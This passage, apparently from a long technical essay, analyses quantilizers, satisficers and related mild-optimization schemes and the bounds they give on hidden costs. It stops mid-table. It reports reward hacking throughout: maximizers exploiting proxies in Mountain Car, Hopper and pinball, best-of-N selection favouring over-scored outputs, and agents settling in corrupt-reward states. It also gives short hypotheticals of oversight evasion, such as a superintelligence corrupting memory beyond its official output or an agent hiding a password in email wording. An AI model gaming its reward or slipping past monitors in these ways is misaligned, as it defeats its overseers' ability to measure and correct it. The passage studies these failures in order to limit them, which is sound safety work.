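This limit follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, since the average squared density ratio under D is at most 1/q. For the ten trading plans, the average squared cost is 25.7. At q = 0.1 this gives a limit of 16, which is worse than the 10 from Taylor's theorem. At q = 0.01 it gives 51, compared with 100 from Taylor's theorem and an actual cost of 50. A designer who knows both averages can use whichever limit is lower. But squaring gives heavy weight to rare, large costs, which are the hardest to estimate.

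On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Huang and colleagues found that accuracy first rose with n and then fell, as predicted, even though the reward model still scored the answers highly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same pattern on GSM8K. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the turning point the hacking threshold and proves that, under its conditions, there is at most one. There is none if the true reward only rises or only falls.

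Adding randomness to the choice among candidates seems to help only a little. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that, in models that control robots, larger samples increasingly favored candidate actions with overestimated scores. The researchers then tried picking at random among 75 candidates, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen. No single degree of randomness gave both the most safe completions and the fewest safety violations under every type of scoring error. The density ratio is capped at 75 whatever the degree of randomness, so randomizing within the sample can reduce the actual harm but doesn't raise the guaranteed limit.

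### Quantilizing as a choice of a few bits

Picking one of 1,024 drafts takes ten bits of information, because 2^10 is 1,024. By the same measure, a quantilizer's selection takes about log₂(1/q) bits, which is 3.3 bits at q = 0.1, 10 bits at q = 0.001 and 30 bits at one in a billion. Each extra bit doubles the limit on cost and at most doubles a non-negative expected utility. If the system works by sampling, each extra bit also doubles the number of draws. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes this as inefficient and suggests that developers would probably get more from a larger model trained for longer. One reply to the post suggests training a second model on the filtered output, which might avoid repeating the draws every time.

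A forum user called itaibn0 took the comparison further in 2021, in a post that LessWrong's *Quantilization* index lists as "Quantilizer ≡ Optimizer with a Bounded Amount of Output". The claim is that a quantilizer with q = 2^−n performs about as well as a perfect optimizer that has only n bits in which to specify its strategy, give or take a constant number of bits. The argument has two halves:

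- **The quantilizer does at least as well.** Suppose D generates strategies at random in a way that favors short descriptions. It then gives the best n-bit strategy a probability of roughly 2^−n or more. That one strategy is enough to fill the quantilizer's top fraction (with a slightly smaller q), so anything the quantilizer chooses scores at least as high.
- **The optimizer does at least as well.** Take a fixed pseudo-random list of strategies drawn from D. About one entry in 2^n belongs to the top fraction 2^−n, so the first such entry probably appears within a small multiple of 2^n places. Specifying its position takes n bits plus a constant, and an optimizer with that many bits can name this entry or a better one.

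The second half works for any D from which someone can generate such a list, but the first half depends heavily on D. If D is human behavior, a short computer program may describe a strategy that no human would carry out, and the quantilizer will never choose it. In that case, n bits of free output may be considerably more powerful than a quantilizer with q = 2^−n.

itaibn0 concluded that quantilizers were a failure, on the grounds that people at Taylor's institute had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and were not satisfied with that approach. A reply in the comments objects that quantilizers are safe or capable only relative to a base distribution, and the post had in effect assumed a random one. Another commenter gives the example of a robot that makes coffee. Almost all random motor commands leave it twitching on the floor, so a quantilizer over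 random commands needs an absurdly small q to achieve anything. But suppose people operate the robot by joystick and manage to make coffee half the time. A quantilizer over their behavior with q = 0.25 has more than enough selection to succeed every time, using two bits of choice, and its expected hidden cost is at most four times theirs.

That seems the right answer to the charge of failure. Two bits make such a difference here because the human operators already know how to make coffee. The commenter describes the result as equivalent to an imitator of humans whose random seed is chosen by a superintelligence with only two bits of output, but notes that the two designs would work differently inside, which may matter for safety. A superintelligence might affect the world other than through its two official bits, for example by using its memory accesses to corrupt nearby memory cells. The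 bound doesn't cover such effects, because it counts only the choice among actions drawn from D.

Improving the base distribution D can therefore reduce the density ratio needed for near-certain success, which lowering q cannot do. If training or prompting raises D's success rate from one in a billion to one in a hundred, the required ratio falls from nearly a billion to nearly 100. However, the guarantee is then a multiple of the new distribution's expected cost. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers prompting a language model to act as an extremely capable person, which should give better plans but raises the odds of a harmful one. For example, the model might imitate a brilliant biologist whose useful invention happens to make engineered pandemics easier. A commenter on the post expects the statistical tradeoff between safety and selection to matter much less than the possibility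 that the training distribution was never safe.

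## What the quantilizer guarantee assumes about hidden costs

The proof of the cost bound works only if hidden costs are zero or positive, which rules out the hidden benefits that real actions often have. For example, a trader may pick a plan that earns little profit in order to keep an important client. A proxy that measures only profit leaves out the value of keeping the client, just as it leaves out damage to the market. Carey worked out what happens to the guarantee when actions can have hidden benefits as well as hidden costs.

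### The robust reward problem

In what Carey calls a robust reward problem, the true performance of an action is

U(a) + I(a)

where I is the unknown part that the proxy utility leaves out. It is the hidden cost with its sign reversed (I = −c), so a negative I is a harm and a positive I is a benefit. The designer knows U and D, and also knows that ordinary behavior is not too harmful on average:

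E_D[I] ≥ −k

The designer may also know an upper or lower bound on I. The best strategy is the one with the highest expected performance under the least favorable I that fits these facts, and which strategy that is depends entirely on the bounds.

**A limit on hidden benefits only.** Suppose no action has a hidden benefit greater than b, while harms can be as large as you like. Then b − I(a) is never negative, so the original theorem applies to it:

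E_Q[b − I] ≤ E_D[b − I] / q ≤ (b + k) / q

Rearranging and adding the proxy utility gives Carey's guarantee:

E_Q[U + I] ≥ E_Q[U] − k/q − b(1 − q)/q

With b = 0, this is Taylor's result. No other policy has a better guarantee. An adversary can give the full benefit b to every action except the one with the highest density ratio, and make that action harmful enough to bring the average under D down to −k. The worst-case loss then depends only on the largest density ratio, and among policies with the same largest ratio, a quantilizer scores highest.

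Possible hidden benefits weaken the guarantee because k limits only the net average hidden cost, and benefits on ordinary plans can offset harm in that average on the plans that the quantilizer favors. For the ten trading plans with k = 1, allowing a hidden benefit of up to 1 on any plan raises the best q from 0.4 to 0.8 and lowers the guarantee from 4.68 to 3.84. Once the possible benefit b reaches about 3.5, the designer does best by copying the traders.

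Suppose no action has a hidden cost greater than L, but benefits can be arbitrarily large. Any policy is then guaranteed at least its expected proxy utility minus L, so the maximizer is guaranteed max U − L. The imitator is still guaranteed E_D[U] − k. Carey shows that no policy has a higher guarantee than the better of these two.

To see why, find the action that a policy S underuses most compared with D. S is then a mixture of D and some policy S′ that never takes this action. An adversary can put a cost of L on every other action and a benefit on this one that is large enough to bring the average under D back up to −k. The D part of the mixture earns E_D[U] − k and the S′ part earns at most max U − L, so S earns at most the larger of the two. (The theorem as printed says that no strategy can beat *either* figure, which cannot be right when they differ, since the maximizer and the imitator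 achieve them. The proof supports only the weaker claim.)

A quantilizer does badly here because it usually excludes some actions. With L = 10, for example, the nine most profitable trading plans could each cause a loss of 10, while plan 10, which the traders choose 8 percent of the time, has a hidden benefit of 102.5. The traders' average is still −1. A quantilizer with q = 0.4 never chooses plan 10, so it always loses 10.

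If hidden costs and hidden benefits can both be arbitrarily large, only an exact imitator of D has any guarantee. Any other policy takes some action a⁺ more often than D does and some action a⁻ less often. If a⁺ has a hidden cost of α/D(a⁺) and a⁻ has a hidden benefit of α/D(a⁻), the two cancel exactly in expectation under D, however large α is, but the other policy has an expected loss proportional to α. Even an agent that copied the traders perfectly, except for moving one percentage point of probability from plan 7 to plan 8, would lose 0.1α.

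The table gives the guaranteed values for the ten plans in each case, with k = 1.

| Limit on I | Always taking plan 1 | Quantilizer, q = 0.4 | Copying the traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never above 0 | −80 | 4.68 | 3.51 |
| Never below −10 | 10 | −2.8 | 3.51 |
| None | No guarantee | No guarantee | 3.51 |

Quantilizing is best only in the top row, and only if very large harm is possible. If the designer knew that plans have no hidden benefits and that no plan does more than 10 in damage, always taking plan 1 would guarantee at least 10, more than twice what any quantilizer with q = 0.4 can guarantee. The theorem therefore suits a designer who worries about very large hidden harm and expects no hidden benefits.

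### Choosing q when the score is uniform

When the top row does apply, k determines the best q. Suppose U is uniform between 0 and 1 under D, so that a quantilizer's average utility is 1 − q/2. With no hidden benefits, its guaranteed value is

1 − q/2 − k/q

The derivative with respect to q is −1/2 + k/q², which is zero at q = √(2k). Substituting this back gives a guarantee of 1 − √(2k).

| k | Best q | Quantilizer's guarantee | Imitator's guarantee |
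|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.4995 |
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.495 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With k = 0.005, the quantilizer is guaranteed 0.90, compared with 0.495 for the imitator. This is a strong argument against the claim that a bounded design must be nearly useless, at least for tasks like this one, where people already do well fairly often.

The choice of q also tolerates a large error in k. If a designer picks q = 0.1 and the real k turns out to be 0.05, ten times the assumed value, the guarantee drops to 0.45. Imitation would have given the same guarantee, so the designer has lost nothing by quantilizing.

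*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes estimating the proxy's error from labeled examples held out from training. If errors can never exceed 1 and the designer finds the proxy exactly right on all 600 actions sampled at random from D, k is at most 0.005 with about 95 percent confidence. Theoretical bounds can replace the held-out data, but they are loose. The post cites a bound of about 16 percent on the error of a digit classifier whose true error was estimated at 1.8 percent. Because q scales with the square root of k, a ninefold overestimate of k makes q only three times too large.

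All this assumes that no plan has a cost above 1. If a plan that people choose once in a million times had a cost of a billion, it would add 1,000 to the average cost, and a sample of 600 would almost certainly miss it.

Assuming a small k also means assuming that common actions have low hidden costs, since staying close to D gives no protection against costly actions that are common. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) constructs a proxy with its largest error on an output that the base model already produces often, so k, in Carey's terms, is large before any optimization. Choosing the policy with the highest proxy reward from a deliberately restricted family gave a proxy reward of 0.87 but a true reward of 0.04, compared with the base model's average true reward of 0.31.

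### Butterfly effects

MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly when the ordinary actions in D tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Taylor suspected this might be true of nearly everything people do. For example, leaving the house a minute later changes which cars meet at a junction, and the consequences spread to people far away. People can't foresee these consequences, so they reasonably ignore them, but a superintelligence might be able to tell which ordinary actions will turn out very well and which very badly.

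The theorem limits average harm without accounting for benefits. Suppose half of all ordinary actions eventually do 1,000 of harm and the other half do 1,000 of good. Their net effect is zero, but their average harm is 500, so at q = 0.1 the theorem allows an average harm of up to 5,000. No action does more than 1,000 of harm, so every action the quantilizer takes could be harmful, with none of the benefits that offset the harm in ordinary behavior.

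Whether the distant effects of a quantilizer's actions cancel out depends on the proxy U. If U is unrelated to those effects, the top tenth of actions contains about as many with good distant effects as with bad ones, so the net effect is about zero. The cancellation fails when U is correlated with the distant effects. There is little reason to expect such a correlation if U measures a firm's profit at the end of the day. But if U measures profit over the next century, it selects for actions with large distant effects, and there is no reason to expect the hidden part of those effects to average out.

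In response to the objection, Carey treated fully general, autonomous tasks as the case with no limits in either direction, where only imitation has a guarantee. Imitation still allows projects such as emulating human brains, or breaking a hard question into many small ones that imitators of people can answer. But Carey observed that such systems would mostly be faster than people, not better at thinking. For fully general tasks, the theorem comes close to the safety-capability dilemma, although it does so by requiring protection against every conceivable I, including ones no one would think plausible.

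### Which tasks fit the model

For narrower tasks, Carey set out four conditions. A modest amount of selection must be enough, so that 1/q can stay small. The designer must convey everything important through either the proxy or the demonstrations. The AI must not make enormous, unseen benefits rarer than when people do the job. And U must vary enough among ordinary actions to justify departing from D.

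The last of these has an exact form. Dropping the lowest-scoring action improves the guarantee whenever its utility is below E_D[U] − k − b, so some quantilizer beats imitation exactly when

E_D[U] − min U > k + b

In the uniform example with no hidden benefits, that means k is below 0.5. This condition is easy to check, and a designer can sometimes make the condition on selection hold. For example, if an AI has to make one paperclip, the designer can ensure that there are many ordinary ways to succeed by leaving wire and simple tools within reach.

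The conditions on what the designer conveys and on unseen benefits are much harder to verify. People can't list all the tacit knowledge they use at work, but the model requires only that they act on it. A careful accountant who never thinks to say "don't forge invoices" still demonstrates that rule every day. The condition on unseen benefits can't be defended this way, because nobody can observe how often they occur. Carey considered it an open question whether any realistic and important task satisfies all four conditions, and thought it would take experiments to find out.

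### Carey's experiments

The three simulated tasks in the 2019 paper were an early attempt. In each, people supplied demonstrations by playing the game.

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy utility | True score | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right at each step | Loses a point for every step taken | Stayed on the right-hand hill and never finished |
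| Hopper | About 3,800 | Average forward lean | Time hopping plus distance covered | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Score in the game | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks". The quantilizers do outperform the maximizers, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper.

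The pattern is also the reverse of what the theory predicts. Video Pinball is the only one of the three tasks where the theorem applies, because the penalty for trapping the ball can never be a benefit. In Hopper, the unknown part has no limit in either direction, so the quantilizer has no guarantee. The quantilizer did well there because people who leaned forward more also tended to hop better, which made the top demonstrations better, so a proxy that works well over ordinary behavior can evidently help more than a guarantee.

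Sample size probably matters too. One percent of 380 pinball games is about four, which is very little for a network to learn from, while one percent of the Hopper runs is nearly forty. *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* (2021) analyzes this tradeoff for a similar method. Its lower bound on improvement has one term that grows as the filter becomes stricter and another for the errors from limited data, imperfect value estimates and imperfect imitation.

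A designer who can sample freely from a generative model avoids the shortage of data. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) draws N answers from a language model and returns one at random from the N/M that score highest. This approximates a quantilizer with q = 1/M, and increasing N improves the approximation without making the selection stricter. The paper shows that this method's performance never declines as N grows, whereas ordinary best-of-N sampling is still liable to reward hacking.

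### Guarding against fewer costs

The density cap is strict because it protects against every possible hidden cost. A designer who can rule out some of these costs can give the agent more freedom.

One way is to limit the agent's impact only where the designer is worried about it, which Taylor called targeted impact. MIRI's summary describes it as a way to get more of the benefits of maximization without a proportional rise in costs. Suppose an AI designs bridges and also orders the materials. Engineers check every design, so the designer worries only about harm that comes through the orders. If the hidden cost depends only on the orders t, grouping together all actions with the same orders gives

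E_P[c] ≤ R · E_D[c]

where R is the largest ratio P(t)/D(t) for any set of orders. The agent can now choose the best bridge it can find for each set of orders, even a bridge that no human would have drawn in a million years, as long as no set of orders becomes more than R times likelier. Its density ratio over whole actions may be astronomical.

This seems to avoid the dilemma because nearly all the usefulness comes from the part of the action that the cap ignores. However, it requires the designer to be right about where harm can come from. If the engineers overlook a flaw in a clever new design, the theorem offers no protection.

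Another way is to guard only against costs that a model could learn to recognize. Developers could train one network to propose actions and another to find a cost function that makes those actions seem much worse than actions from D. They already train pairs of networks like this. The method doesn't require anyone to write down the true cost, and it avoids making 1/q draws for every decision, which is a large number when q is tiny.

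Excluding some cost functions can give a guarantee to policies that had none, such as always choosing the same steering angle. Suppose D is uniform over angles from 0 to 1, and the cost changes by at most K per unit of angle. If one angle has cost m, the graph of the cost around it must lie on or above a triangle with height m and area m²/K. As long as the angle is not too near either end, the average cost is then at least m²/K, so the angle's cost is at most √(K · E_D[c]). With K = 10 and an average cost of 0.001, always choosing such an angle has a cost of at most 0.1.

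Costs that vary smoothly are easy to learn, but the worrying ones often don't vary smoothly. Every network the developers can train may fail to detect an email that hides a password in its choice of words, and the weaker constraint would then let the agent send it far more often than a person would. The full density cap limits how much more often the agent can send it, whether or not anyone can recognize the harm.

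### Cutting off the top of the distribution

The remaining change is to assume that the proxy is less reliable for some actions, typically those with high proxy scores, than for others. Taylor's accuracy condition doesn't make this distinction. Under that condition, an adversary's error of 10 counts the same on either of two equally common plans, even if the designer knows that the proxy is much less reliable for one of them.

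Suppose instead that the designer can assign each action a typical error s(a), and that the condition is

E_D[c(a)/s(a)] ≤ k

By the same argument as before, the agent's worst-case loss is k times the largest value of P(a) · s(a)/D(a). Each action therefore has its own cap, proportional to D(a)/s(a), and the best policy is a quantilizer over a new base distribution that gives less probability to actions with unreliable scores. For the ten trading plans, let s be 50 for plan 1 and 1 for the others. With a cap of 10 · D(a)/s(a), the agent chooses plan 1 0.2 percent of the time instead of 10 percent. It earns 10.0 and does 1.3 of damage, while the ordinary quantilizer with q = 0.1 earns 11.2 and does 6.0.

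*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* reaches a similar result with a more general measure of reliability. The agent has a probability distribution over the true utility of each policy, and the designer knows how well these distributions predict true utility on average over ordinary policies. A large error counts for less where the agent was already very uncertain. In the post's numerical examples, the best policy sometimes looks like a quantilizer that excludes the policies with the highest estimated utility, because those estimates are too noisy.

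In simple statistical models, actions with the highest scores can be worse than those with middling scores. In *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart*, the score is the true value plus a random error whose typical size differs from action to action. The expected true value is highest at a modest positive score. Beyond that it falls back toward zero, the average for all actions, because a very high score mostly indicates an action with a very large error. When the researchers combined three sources of error with different averages, the expected true value rose and fell several times, with bad stretches in the middle of the range, so removing the top scores is not always enough.

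An agent that knew these distributions exactly would not need a quantilizer, but nobody has the right distribution, as the team's report explains. An agent that maximizes expected value under mistaken beliefs about the errors is maximizing another proxy.

Small mistakes can matter a great deal. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers a scorer that rates correct answers higher on average but gives wrong answers more widely spread scores. With normally distributed scores, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

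n\* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

samples, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, n\* is about 7. If the standard deviations differ by 0.25, it is about 3,000. A designer who was slightly wrong about the spread would put the cutoff in completely the wrong place.

One can also measure instead of guessing. *Whether or Where?* (2026) takes a fixed set of candidate answers and checks how well the ranking by proxy score matches true quality among the top-ranked answers, then uses separate data to test a rule for how many samples to draw. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses a limited number of true labels to correct the proxy before optimization, and finds that the choice of which outputs to label determines how much performance is lost. Both methods require someone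 to establish the true value of high-scoring outputs, which is feasible for math problems with known answers but much less feasible for a trading plan whose damage appears only after someone carries it out.

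## How the bounds change when decisions are repeated

A trading system picks a plan every day. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make a plan ten times more likely than it is under D, so it can make some pairs of plans 100 times more likely over two days, and some sequences 100,000 times more likely over a five-day week. When MIRI announced Taylor's work, it acknowledged that ordinary quantilizers "behave poorly in repeated games".

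### How the cost factor compounds

Suppose an agent makes T decisions and quantilizes each one separately, and that people following D also decide independently each time. The probability of a sequence of actions is then a product, and each term is at most 1/q times its value under D:

Q(a₁) · … · Q(a_T) ≤ D(a₁) · … · D(a_T) / q^T

The single-decision proof also applies to whole sequences, so the expected hidden cost is at most (1/q)^T times that of D. The actual cost can reach this limit. Suppose the market crashes only after five consecutive days of trades from the most profitable tenth. Traders who chose independently each day would cause a crash in one week out of 100,000, while the quantilizer would cause one every week.

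Taylor's example is a game in which an agent names a number between 0 and 1, gains that much utility, and then plays a second time. D picks both numbers uniformly at random. An agent that quantilizes each game separately with q = 0.125 always picks two numbers above 0.875. D picks such a pair with probability 1/64, so if all the hidden cost comes from these pairs, the agent's expected cost is 64 times that of D.

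The agent could instead treat the two numbers as a single choice and sample from the top eighth of pairs, those that add up to at least 1.5. No pair is then more than 8 times as likely as under D, so the cost factor is at most 8.

| Method | Largest density ratio | Average total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling from D | 1 | 1.00 |
| Two separate choices, q = 0.354 | 8 | 1.65 |
| One joint choice, q = 0.125 | 8 | 1.67 |
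| Two separate choices, q = 0.125 | 64 | 1.88 |

With only two games, choosing jointly is barely better than choosing separately with the same total factor. The difference matters more with many decisions.

### Spreading a fixed factor over many decisions

Suppose a designer will accept a total factor of 1,000 over 100 decisions. If the agent quantilizes each decision separately with the same q, (1/q)^100 must equal 1,000, so q ≈ 0.933 and the agent leaves out only the lowest-scoring 7 percent of ordinary behavior. With the ten trading plans, it would choose the worthless plan 10 about 1.4 percent of the time instead of 8 percent, and otherwise trade much as people do. Its average daily profit would rise from 4.51 to 4.83.

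The next table extends Taylor's number game to more rounds, with the total factor still at 1,000. Sampling from D earns 0.5 per decision.

| Number of decisions | q for each separate choice | Average utility per decision, separate choices | Average utility per decision, one joint choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.9995 | 0.9995 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.5003 | 0.51 |

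With separate choices, the total gain over D never exceeds about 3.5, however long the game lasts. With a joint choice, it grows roughly with the square root of the number of decisions and reaches about 97 after 10,000. Either way, the gain per decision shrinks toward zero. An agent that acts every minute for years, and must keep every conceivable hidden cost within a fixed factor of D's, will behave almost exactly like D.

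This strongly supports the safety-capability dilemma, but it assumes that every decision matters about equally. If only one of the 100 decisions is important, the agent can copy D in the other 99 and use the whole factor of 1,000 on the important one.

Carey also used joint choice to apply the theory to games with many steps. There, an "action" is an entire policy and the proxy utility is the total for a whole episode, so with q = 0.01 the factor for each episode is 100, no matter how many moves it contains. But the factor compounds again if the agent makes a new joint choice for each episode and some harm depends on several episodes together. Choosing over a longer period avoids this, but the agent must then predict the results of months or years of behavior.

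### Assuming that costs add up

The simplest repair is to assume that each decision does its own harm, and that the total is the sum:

c(a₁, …, a_T) = c′(a₁) + … + c′(a_T)

The single-decision theorem then applies to each term, so the agent's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of D for each decision and therefore for the total. In Taylor's two-game example, the factor for separate choices falls from 64 to 8. The bound no longer depends on the number of decisions, so the agent can use q = 0.1 every day indefinitely.

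Many ordinary harms don't add up in this way. Twenty doses of a painkiller in a day can kill, even though a single dose may be harmless. Taylor gave a more extreme counterexample, in which an AI buys or sells one share of Google every minute, and D assigns each choice a probability of one half. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the resulting file as a program. If the trades spell out the source code of a hostile AI, the computer will run it.

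The whole sequence is 2^1,000,000 times as likely as under D, even though no single trade is more than twice as likely. A designer who assumed that harm simply adds up across trades would conclude from the single-trade limit that this AI does at most twice the harm of random trading. A joint cap of 1,000 would effectively rule out the sequence, because D produces any particular sequence of a million trades with a probability of about 1 in 10^301,030.

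Taylor did not think independent quantilization would lead to this outcome. An agent that ranks each trade by that trade's profit has no reason to spell out a program. The danger is that the additive guarantee would also hold for an agent that did so on purpose. Taylor left open whether an intermediate assumption could allow independent quantilization but rule out the program.

One option is to assume that each harm depends on at most 40 consecutive decisions, and to cap the density ratio of every run of 40 decisions at 1,000. Independent quantilization meets this cap with q = 0.84, for any total number of decisions. D makes any particular run of 40 trades with probability about one in a trillion, so the cap limits the agent's probability of spelling out a given program to at most about one in a billion. The designer would still have to justify the number 40, and harms such as the gradual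 loss of a customer's trust could easily involve more decisions.

### Quantilizing over states

Another way to avoid compounding is to randomize only once. Everitt and colleagues proved that no agent can do well if any reward might be wrong in any way. They also analyzed a quantilizing agent under the more favorable assumption that at most m of the N states it moves among are corrupt, meaning that the reward it observes there may be false. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1.

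The agent wanders at random until it has visited every state. It then picks one at random from all the states with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays forever. The theorem sets δ = 1 − √(m/N) and limits the agent's long-run regret per step to

1 − (1 − √(m/N))²

The proof needs high rewards to be common. For every δ, at most a fraction δ of the states may have a true reward below δ, so at least half of them must have a reward of 0.5 or more. The agent therefore has at least (1 − δ)N states to choose from, and at most m of them are corrupt. In the worst case it gets nothing in a corrupt state and exactly δ in any other, so its average true reward is at least

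δ · (1 − m / ((1 − δ)N))

The theorem's choice of δ maximizes this expression. With 10,000 states, 10 of them corrupt, δ is about 0.968. The agent picks from at least 316 states, has at most a 3.2 percent chance of ending up in a corrupt one, and has regret of at most 0.062. The limit on regret rises to 0.19 if one state in 100 is corrupt, and to 0.53 if one in ten is.

Everitt and colleagues also proved that, under the same assumptions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can have a regret of 1 − 1/N, or 0.9999 in this example. An agent that tries to infer the true reward from the observed one can have the same regret, because it can't tell which states are corrupt.

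The quantilizing agent needs no human demonstrations because its base distribution is uniform over states, but this makes its guarantee depend on how the designer divides the world into states. Describing the corrupt situations in finer detail would turn one corrupt state into many and weaken the guarantee, even though the world itself had not changed. The agent also has to visit every state before it chooses, which would be reckless in a dangerous environment. The regret bound does not reflect this risk because it averages over an infinite future. The guarantee also assumes that the agent can stay in any state it chooses, which the researchers say is typically false in practice.

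Everitt and colleagues offer a more general agent for environments where it can't remain in one state. Sampling among high-reward policies would not be enough, because many of them might collect their reward from the same corrupt state. The general agent instead finds policies that draw their reward from separate sets of states, and favors policies with larger sets. The guarantee is often weak, since an agent that spends most of its time traveling between rewarding states can meet only a very low δ. They describe this version as unsuitable for practical use.

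They also tested the simpler agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and between one and four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. With four goal tiles, Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, stayed on the corrupt tile and averaged a true reward of about 0.01, while the quantilizing agents averaged between 0.67 and 0.77. With one goal tile, the quantilizing agents averaged 0.38, 0.13 and 0.05 for δ = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. In theory, all three thresholds select the same two tiles, so each should average about 0.45. The implementation evidently did not match the theory closely. The theorem also doesn't cover this grid, because most of its tiles have low rewards.

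### Quantilal control

V. Kosoy found a version of quantilization for environments where actions affect later options and the agent can't stay in a good state. The environment is a finite Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The agent knows the reward R(s) of each state, but not a penalty c(s) ≥ 0 that the reward leaves out. It also has a trusted reference policy, which plays the role of D. The designer knows only that the reference policy's average penalty is at most k.

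Let Z_P(s) be the share of time that policy P spends in state s, giving less weight to later steps, and let Z_D(s) be the same share for the reference policy. In the worst case, an adversary puts the whole penalty on the state that P overuses most, so the guaranteed value of P is

E_{Z_P}[R] − k · max_s Z_P(s)/Z_D(s)

A quantilal policy maximizes this value. The formula is the same as Taylor's for a single decision, except that the density ratio is now taken over visits to states. It does not grow with the number of steps.

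A quantilal policy doesn't usually sample from a top fraction of states, because the agent can't choose its visits freely. A climber, for example, can't spend a tenth of the time on summits without also spending time climbing. Kosoy showed that the policy can always be stationary, meaning that its choice probabilities depend only on the current state, provided that the weight on later steps shrinks by a constant factor each time. If a policy's choices depend on the past, the designer can average them over all its visits to each state. The averaged policy visits each state as often as the original did, so it has the same guarantee.

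Kosoy also gave a linear-programming algorithm that computes the guaranteed value and a nearly optimal stationary policy in polynomial time, and later noted that an exact algorithm is also possible. Quantilizing in this model is therefore not fundamentally harder than maximizing.

The bound assumes that penalties belong to individual states and add up over time. This is weaker than assuming that each action does its own harm, because a state can include a record of the past. In the share-trading example, the state could include the file that the other computer is writing. Random trading would almost never reach the state where that file contains the harmful program, so the limit on visits would keep the agent away from it. But the running time is polynomial in the number of states, and a million trades can produce about 10^301,030 different files. To keep the list of states manageable, the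 designer has to decide which parts of the past could matter, much like choosing the length of the runs in the intermediate assumption.

### Small departures that add up

More recent theorems also compare how often policies visit states, because comparing their actions isn't enough. Suppose a patient is in danger after five low doses of insulin in a row. If doctors give a low dose 10 percent of the time and an agent 20 percent of the time, each dose is only twice as likely to be low with the agent, but any given run of five doses is 32 times as likely to be all low.

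Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proved that almost no limit on the difference between two policies' action probabilities can guarantee anything about true reward in general. Limiting the difference between their visits does give a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and let g be the agent's gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations. If χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' visits to pairs of states and actions, the gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is at least

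(g − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculated the exact worst case over all true rewards with this correlation:

r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

With r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and g = 0.9, the earlier formula guarantees a gain of 0.38 and the exact one 0.46. If g is only 0.5, both guarantees are negative, so the agent might do worse than the base policy. Neither formula guarantees anything if the agent visits states that the base policy never visits.

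Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of limit in simulations, including one where an agent gives insulin and the proxy puts too much weight on saving money. The table shows the true reward in thousands, and values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy with no penalty | −599.0 |
| Penalized for different actions (chi-squared) | −74.8 |
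| Penalized for different visits (chi-squared) | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

The agent penalized when its visits differed from the base policy's achieved most of the possible improvement, which is evidence against the claim that staying near a base policy makes an agent useless. However, the researchers report results for the best penalty weight, which would be harder to choose for a designer who can't observe the true reward. The kind of penalty mattered less in a traffic simulation, where agents with either penalty did much better than the base policy. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two penalties are identical. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to diverge as developers train language models to act over many turns or use tools.

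Departures can also compound when developers retrain a system repeatedly. If each new policy can be up to twice as likely as the last to take a given action, the density ratio relative to the original policy can reach 1,024 after ten rounds. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) avoids this by limiting every new policy's density ratio relative to a safe initial policy. The paper proves by induction that if the risk is under control in one round, it stays under control in the next. The method estimates the limit from data, and the proof requires that the limit change only slightly when one data point changes.

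*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) proposes a method that doesn't use a reference policy. When a new experience looks surprising, the agent predicts the policies it would learn with and without that experience, scores both by its current estimate of their value, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, the resulting agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

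The agent needs some initial data free of reward hacking so that it can learn to estimate value correctly. If its estimates are always within ε of the true value, accepting an experience can lower true performance by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out. This bound applies to each experience separately, so the theorem doesn't rule out a loss of 2,000ε after 1,000 experiences. The losses add up instead of multiplying, but they could still be serious unless ε is very small.

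## Satisficers and why a threshold alone gives no guarantee

A satisficer is a simpler kind of mild optimizer than a quantilizer. It has a threshold t and may choose any action a with U(a) ≥ t. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea in the 1950s to describe how people make decisions. Its appeal for AI is that an agent whose threshold is a profit of 8 has no need to crash the market for a profit of 20.

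But the agent has no reason to avoid the crash either. Among the ten trading plans, a threshold of 8 admits plans 1 to 4, and the definition doesn't specify which one the agent takes. All the agents in this table are satisficers with a threshold of 8.

| How the agent chooses | Average proxy utility | Average hidden cost | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
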